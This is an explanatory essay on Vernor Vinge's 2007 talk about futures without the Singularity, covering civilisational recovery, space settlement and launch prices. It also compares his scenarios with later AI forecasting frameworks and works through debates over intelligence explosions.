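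Vinge listed three works that speculate about recovery and wished he had better ones. In *The Challenge of Man's Future* (1954), Harrison Brown warned that an industrial civilisation might be impossible to rebuild once people had used up the richest ores and fuels. Herman Kahn, by contrast, guessed in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that the American economy would need about a year to recover from a war with 2 million dead and a century from one with 160 million. The third work was Vinge's own novel, whose programmer-archaeologists reappear in the talk as "software dumpster divers".

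In interviews, Vinge's views are closer to Kahn's. He told Prometheus that humanity could come back "quite fast" unless it was extinct. In 2012 he said survivors would have an advantage over people 10,000 years ago because they would know what was possible. Ruined cities would be richer in ore than most natural deposits, and would also hold finished goods such as steel beams. He had come to agree with the novelist David Weber that some areas could return to the technology of 1800 to 1900 within one human lifetime, though population would take much longer to recover. At 1 per cent growth a year, a population cut to a hundredth of its size would need about 460 years.

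Survivors could also skip some stages of technological development. In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, Vinge described a character in *The Children of the Sky* who has a library devoted to rebuilding technology. It draws on thousands of years of study by hobbyists, who found that a society can skip much of the development between Elizabethan England and a high-tech civilisation.

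Vinge made an exception for fossil fuels, and recent work on recovery also treats their depletion as a serious difficulty. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* (2014) explains how survivors might rebuild basic technology, thinks a second industrial revolution without cheap coal would be possible but much harder. Charcoal can replace coal in steelmaking, as it still does in parts of Brazil, but producing it takes a lot of forest. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), expects recovery even from a very severe collapse, but counts the loss of easily mined coal among the main reasons it might fail.

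There is some reason for optimism that survivors could redevelop farming, because people in several parts of the world invented it independently after the last ice age. Industrialisation happened only once, so nobody can tell whether it was likely. Knowing that something is possible may not be enough to recreate it. Europeans could still see the Pantheon's concrete dome for more than a thousand years after they lost the Roman skill of making such buildings. Modern survivors would have far more books to learn from than those Europeans did.

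If Vinge was right about recovery, his first future, A Return to MADness, looks less plausible. In it, the survivors of a nuclear war dwindle to extinction, even though they too have ruined cities to mine and know what is possible. Vinge did say that a wrecked ecosphere could prevent a comeback, and this scenario probably depends on that happening. Otherwise, nuclear war would more likely be one of the collapses in The Wheel of Time, from which civilization recovers.

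Recovering once would not be enough, because each new civilisation would face the same dangers. Suppose that every time people regain modern technology, they have a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a 20 per cent chance of becoming permanently safe and a 70 per cent chance of collapsing and starting again. They would eventually reach safety two times out of three. But if each collapse used up resources and halved the chance of reaching safety the next time, their overall chance would drop to about 32 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Vinge's exception for fossil fuels matters, since a later civilisation could reuse metal from ruined cities but not coal that had already been burnt.

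### One civilisation as a single experiment

Vinge noticed how often he had said "Who knows?" about the most serious questions, such as how dangerous MAD is. Scenario planning helps, but he thought broad experience was better, and humanity has only one history to study. Similarly, a person can't work out the risks of a diet from a single life, and even the example of parents may not help much. The Framingham Heart Study could, because from 1948 it followed more than 5,000 residents of a Massachusetts town and compared those who developed heart disease with those who did not.

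The record of nuclear peace shows how little can be learned from one history. States have gone 81 years since Nagasaki without another nuclear attack. By the usual statistical standard, this rules out only a yearly risk above about 3.6 per cent. At that risk, the chance of getting through the next century without an attack would be less than 3 per cent. The record is also biased, since nobody would be left to study a history that ended in extinction.

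For this reason, Vinge called self-sufficient settlements away from Earth the best hope for long-term survival. People living there could survive a disaster on Earth. Over time, dozens or even thousands of separate societies could also share their experience by radio, which he thought would be easy with 1980s technology. If thirty similar, independent societies each survived for a century, they would provide 3,000 years of evidence, enough to rule out a yearly risk above about 0.1 per cent.

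One settlement is enough for insurance, but the comparison needs many settlements and centuries of waiting. It would also work badly for the rarest disasters. In Locus' *Vernor Vinge* (2008), Vinge praised Nassim Taleb's argument that ordinary statistics fail where "unboundedly deadly surprises" are possible, and added that this is truer the more human ingenuity is involved. A new weapon could be such a surprise, and all the settlements might get it at about the same time. In the 2013 essay, Vinge wrote that the worst danger from MAD lasts only while humanity lives in a space smaller than the reach of its weapons, so the settlements would also have to be far apart.

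The Golden Age would allow gentler experiments on Earth, with different population sizes and lifespans at different times. Vinge did not want to rely on these experiments, because nobody can be sure that they are living in the Golden Age or that the experiments won't destroy civilisation.

### The danger and cost of leaving Earth

Vinge answered several objections to settling space. He thought the complaint that it distracts from cleaning up the Earth was beyond logical debate. He suggested that civilisations in the asteroid belt might have more potential wealth than those on Earth, in response to the claim that people have nowhere to go. He also wrote that the stars are "NOT too far" for anyone thinking in thousands of years. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of light speed would reach the nearest one in a little over four centuries.

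He took more seriously the danger that cheap access to space is close to being a weapon of mass destruction. In 2012 he explained that objects at orbital speed can carry enough energy to threaten a city, depending on their mass. One kilogram moving at 7.8 kilometres per second has about as much energy as 7 kilograms of TNT, so a 100-tonne spacecraft carries the equivalent of about 0.7 kilotons. Matching the Hiroshima bomb would take some 2,000 tonnes, even if nothing burned up in the atmosphere. Rockets are more dangerous as carriers of nuclear warheads, which several states already have.

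Anyone able to move a large asteroid could do far more damage with it than any bomb could, and Vinge expected people to watch such objects very carefully. This danger would probably increase over time, because the ability to move asteroids would grow as settlement succeeded, although Vinge hoped that the danger from space travel would be small and short-term. Settlements would protect humanity as a whole from asteroid attacks sooner than they protected the people on Earth.

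The practical obstacle was the price of launches. In 2007, launching a kilogram into low Earth orbit cost $5,000 to $10,000, and Vinge saw no fall in the price since about 1980. High launch prices limit what anyone can send and make the cargo more expensive, because it has to be unusually light and reliable. He called human spaceflight on these terms a "doubly gold-plated sham" and urged people to reject any major programme that did not first aim to cut launch prices at least tenfold.

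Prices have fallen since then, but not by that much. In the mid-2020s, SpaceX has charged roughly $70 million for a standard launch of its Falcon 9 rocket, which can carry about 17 tonnes to low orbit when the company recovers the booster. This comes to about $4,000 per kilogram, or $2,600 in 2007 money, a fall of between a half and three-quarters. Christopher Couluris, a SpaceX manager, put the company's own costs at $28 million per launch in 2020, or about $1,600 per kilogram, so the company has kept much of the saving from reusable rockets. SpaceX intends its larger Starship rocket to be fully reusable and much cheaper, but the price will depend on how often it can fly each one.

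To bring launch prices down, Vinge suggested prizes, basic research by NASA, and a promise by governments or large companies to buy a certain amount of launch business each year from anyone who could meet a set price. In December 2008, NASA ordered twelve cargo flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion, before Falcon 9 had ever flown. The contract worked in much the same way as the promise Vinge proposed, though it went to a chosen company rather than being open to anyone. Vinge feared that a military arms race was the most likely route to cheap launches, and that it might be part of a return to MADness.

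Even a tenfold cut would solve only the transport problem. A self-sufficient settlement would have to grow its food, recycle its air and water, and eventually make its own machines and medicines. People have lived on the International Space Station since 2000, and its crews still depend on regular deliveries from Earth.

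## Reception and use in AI forecasting

Most people who wrote about Vinge's talk in 2007 described it without arguing with it. The only question from the discussion in Brand's summary is his own, which was about how long AIs would be dangerous rather than a future without them. Paul Gilster wrote about the talk the next day at Centauri Dreams, his website on interstellar travel. He thought The Wheel of Time was perhaps the most plausible of the three futures, but he gave no argument and was more interested in settling space. The technology blogger Brian Wang agreed with Vinge about longer lives and cheaper access to space, the parts of the talk that are easiest to accept because they make sense whether or not the Singularity comes.

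IEET's *Vinge* (2007), from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, mentions the talk in a single sentence. The liveliest response came on KurzweilAI, a website founded by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which reprinted the talk. In a long thread there, some readers found it hard to imagine the Singularity not happening, while others warned against treating it as inevitable.

Forecasters seem to have cited the talk rarely since then. Nick Bostrom, who had debated the Singularity with Vinge in 1998, circulated a paper in 2007 that covers many of the same topics. The published version, *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009), cites only one work by Vinge, his 1993 essay. Several later writers have described similar futures, but that doesn't show they got the idea from Vinge.

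### Did Vinge think the Singularity was inevitable?

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by Fisher and Severini of Georgetown University's government department, divides participants in the AI debate into sceptics and "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists think this change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. Fisher and Severini put Vinge in the strong group and Bostrom in the weak one.

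They cite Vinge's 1993 essay and his 1983 piece in Omni, which they call the first published statement that the Singularity is inevitable. According to them, Vinge thought three mechanisms in the 1993 essay were enough to guarantee the Singularity: accelerating technical progress, minds that design better minds, and competition for the advantages these would bring.

This reading has some support. Vinge's 1993 prediction is unconditional, but his argument about competition applies only if the Singularity is possible, which leaves open whether the technology will ever be good enough.

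Fisher and Severini call Bostrom a weak transformationalist because his position depends on technical progress continuing and superintelligence being feasible. Vinge's position depended on the same two conditions, and his whole 2007 talk considers the possibility that one of them fails. He had also accepted in 1998 that the Singularity was one scenario among several. By Fisher and Severini's test, he was a weak transformationalist with unusually high confidence, at least from 1993 onwards. The talk isn't evidence of what he believed in 1983, so they may be right about the Omni piece.

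They also warn that people who believe the technology is inevitable feel pressure to build it before their rivals do. Vinge's argument about competition could have this effect on readers, whatever he intended. A company has little reason to hold back if it believes a ban only ensures that someone else will build the technology first.

### Other maps of the future

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He defines posthumanity as a radical change in the human condition, which could come suddenly through a singularity or gradually through ordinary growth.

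In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky considers what would happen if the economy kept growing by 2 per cent a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's. He thinks growth is much more likely to stagnate, explode until it reaches its limits, or collapse.

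*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, sets out five scenarios that concern only AI. In AI-Fizzle, progress in AI stalls. In Futurama and AI-Dystopia, AI changes the world, for better in the first and for worse in the second, but civilisation recognisably continues. Civilisation as we know it ends in the other two, with something like paradise in Singularia and catastrophe in Paperclipalypse. Aaronson and Barak assign no probabilities, and note that humanity could move from one world to another.

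| Vinge | Bostrom | Karnofsky | Aaronson and Barak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological Singularity | Sudden posthumanity | Explosion | Singularia or Paperclipalypse |
| Age of Failed Dreams | Plateau | Stagnation | AI-Fizzle |
| A Return to MADness | Extinction | Collapse | Not covered |
| The Golden Age | Plateau, then perhaps gradual posthumanity | Stagnation | Not covered |
| The Wheel of Time | Recurrent collapse | Repeated growth and decline | Not covered |

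Some of these matches are loose. LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle* defines that world as one where AI's overall effect stays smaller than that of the industrial or computer revolution. Vinge defined the Age of Failed Dreams by its cause, the failure of software. Chips could therefore keep improving in an AI-Fizzle world, at least for a while. All three of Vinge's long futures could also occur there, because Aaronson and Barak are concerned with what AI does rather than what people do without it.

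Karnofsky uses "collapse" to mean that growth never returns to its present rate. Vinge's Wheel of Time scenario, in which civilisation recovers, is closer to a separate zigzag line on Karnofsky's chart. Karnofsky's arithmetic does not rule out The Golden Age, because even a tenfold rise in power over 10,000 years needs growth of only about 0.02 per cent a year.

Some of Bostrom's arguments count against several of Vinge's futures, although he wasn't replying to the talk. He thinks an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would be unlikely to cause extinction, and he finds it hard to imagine a collapse that people survive but can never rebuild from. Both points make the ending of A Return to MADness less plausible.

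Bostrom also doubts that civilisation could go on collapsing and recovering forever. The cause of the collapses would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, but never strong enough to kill everyone. If each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or lasting safety, and that chance doesn't shrink towards zero too quickly, the pattern must eventually stop. If the chance were 10 per cent per cycle, the probability of the pattern lasting beyond twenty cycles would be about one in eight.

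This is a good argument against an endless Wheel of Time, but Vinge didn't need an endless one. His diagram covered the next 50,000 years, and he accepted that the worst disaster could kill everyone. Twenty cycles of 2,000 years each would fill most of that period, so the Wheel of Time is still plausible as a description of a long stretch of history.

Bostrom's objection to a technological plateau is more damaging, because it applies to the Age of Failed Dreams itself. If advanced technology is hard only because it takes many difficult steps, people will eventually complete them. A plateau would be permanent only if the necessary systems were enormously complex, could not tolerate errors, and could not be developed by trial and error or from separately tested parts. Neural networks don't fit this description, since training is largely trial and correction.

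The barrier would also have to block every route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology. Vinge's definition of the Singularity creates the same problem because it includes the biological route. Bad software would probably slow biologists down, but the Age of Failed Dreams scenario needs another reason why they never succeed.

### Powerful AI without an unknowable break

In Futurama and AI-Dystopia, AI has very large effects, but people can still recognise their civilisation. *A Medium Scenario* (2025) calls such futures "medium", as opposed to "low" ones, in which new AI has little effect, and "high" ones, in which superintelligence brings dystopia, utopia or extinction. Vinge's 2007 talk has no counterpart to Futurama or AI-Dystopia because he presented only high and low futures.

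Vinge had come closer to the middle case in 1993, when he described a glut of technical riches. One of his 2005 USENIX scenarios, Ubiquitous Law Enforcement, has software powerful enough to police everyone and would fit easily into AI-Dystopia. He left it out in 2007, when he was asking what would happen if software failed.

Many forecasters think the middle case is likely. In August 2025, 245 forecasters on Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) gave Futurama 29.9 per cent and AI-Dystopia 26.3 per cent, more than half in total, and gave Singularia 18.3 per cent. Traders on Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* put 45 per cent on Futurama and AI-Dystopia together and 10 per cent on AI-Fizzle. These forecasts are weak evidence about the future, because the questions close in 2050 and 2150 and depend on somebody's judgement of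 which world we are in. But they show that the talk leaves out futures that many people who think about AI take seriously.

The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a future without the Singularity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a technology people use, not a separate species with a will of its own. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

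Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to go on improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want to know whether testing could become faster too, for instance by simulating part of it on computers. Others conclude from such delays that AI won't matter much, or expect superintelligence to remove them.

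The economist John Quiggin leans towards a more uneven result. Quiggin (2026), *The singularity and the knife-edge*, describes two possibilities. Superintelligent agents might become a reality and AI would take over the economy, or AI might transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. He finds the second "a bit more plausible" but says no one can tell for sure. Quiggin (2026), *The Singularity has been postponed*, which reposts his 2005 review of a book by Kurzweil, gives an older example of uneven progress. He could by then download shelves full of books in minutes, but his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a steamship would have needed in his great-grandfather's day.

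Quiggin's argument depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much buyers change the quantity they buy when the price changes. If computing became ten times cheaper, total spending on it would rise by 58 per cent with an elasticity of 1.2, fall by 37 per cent with an elasticity of 0.8, and stay the same with an elasticity of 1. Quiggin says the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades. If it stays there, AI companies won't earn the revenue they expect, most of the money they have invested will be lost, and the data-centre boom will stop.

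Quiggin's account better supports the doubtful step about demand in Vinge's argument. In it, hardware investment could collapse even if the software works, because people don't want enough of what it produces. The record chip sales of 2026 don't rule this out.

### Will AI speed up its own research?

People who expect a sharper break usually think AI will take over AI research. *Prospect* magazine contrasts *AI as Normal Technology* with the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects this to happen quickly. I. J. Good's feedback loop would then produce a superintelligence that could find ways around slow institutions. Kapoor and colleagues note that many heads of AI companies expect a century of progress within a few years.

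As Bostrom points out, a feedback loop leads to an intelligence explosion only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of AI doubles the speed of research and the first takes a year to build. If each new generation needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and an unlimited number would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but it would be very fast. If each generation instead needs three times as much work, the waits grow to 18 months and then 27, and the explosion never happens.

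Research has been getting harder in many fields. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. That decline would not stop an explosion if AI made researchers twice as productive every year, and the estimate is based on research done by humans.

Kapoor and colleagues examine whether AI can do AI research at all. They accept that it has improved rapidly at tasks with easily checked answers, but see a growing gap between its performance on these and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is direct evidence about the step that matters most, but it covers only the agents tested, and the field changes within months. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly, and a run of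 accepted papers would seriously weaken their case.

### What forecasters can use the scenarios for

A forecast of transformative AI has to be more convincing than the alternatives, which is hard to judge if nobody has described them. Vinge described the cause, symptoms and long-term future of one alternative. Policy planners now use similar scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that governments can check whether a policy would work in all of them.

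Sceptical forecasts need the same scrutiny as enthusiastic ones. Fisher and Severini describe how Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of the Singularity, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use in 2005 and expected use to stabilise at around 72 per cent. Internet use in the United States is now about 92 per cent and still rising.

The scenarios can also help people interpret evidence, but only alongside a middle case in which AI is powerful but causes no unknowable break. Suppose a forecaster thinks the Singularity and the Age of Failed Dreams are equally likely, and that booming demand for chips is three times as likely on the way to a Singularity as in the Age of Failed Dreams. Seeing the boom should raise the probability of a Singularity from 50 to 75 per cent. If the forecaster adds the middle case, gives all three the same initial probability, and expects the boom as strongly in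 the middle case as on the way to a Singularity, the same evidence raises the probability of a Singularity only from 33 to 43 per cent. Anyone who considers only Vinge's two possibilities will mistake evidence that software is succeeding for evidence that the Singularity is near.

Other signs would better distinguish the Singularity from the middle case. One is whether AI agents can do open-ended research without human help. Another, which Vinge suggested in 1998, is whether the best research groups stop running short of scientists. Sales of chips and AI services are much weaker evidence, because they could rise for years in either future.

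Vinge's futures also support an argument that the absence of superhuman AI would not make the world safe:

1. If superhuman AI never arrives, people still have nuclear weapons and can develop other dangerous technologies.
2. Some of these could destroy civilisation or kill everyone.
3. The failure of AI would not remove the conflicts and mistakes that might lead people to use them.
4. Even a small yearly risk becomes large over a long enough time, unless it falls.
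5. A long future without superhuman AI would therefore carry grave risks, unless people found a way to reduce them.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. Nuclear weapons and the rivalries behind them existed long before modern AI. A world with poor software would probably be slower to invent new weapons, but it would keep the ones it has.

The argument depends more on the fourth premise. With a constant 0.1 per cent yearly risk of a disaster from which humanity never recovers, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 37 per cent. If the same risk halves every century, the chance is about 87 per cent, however long the future lasts. The argument therefore shows that people would need to keep reducing the danger, not that disaster is inevitable. Vinge's proposed space settlements were one way to do this.

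The argument also does not show that a world without superhuman AI would be more dangerous than one with it. Bostrom says that superintelligence would pose grave risks, but that a civilisation that survived its creation might be much safer afterwards. Someone who wants to delay AI can accept the whole argument, because a delay need not last forever. If the risk of permanent disaster is 0.1 per cent a year, waiting fifty years would add about 5 percentage points to the total risk. The delay would improve humanity's chances of survival only if it reduced the risk from the eventual arrival of superhuman AI by more than that.
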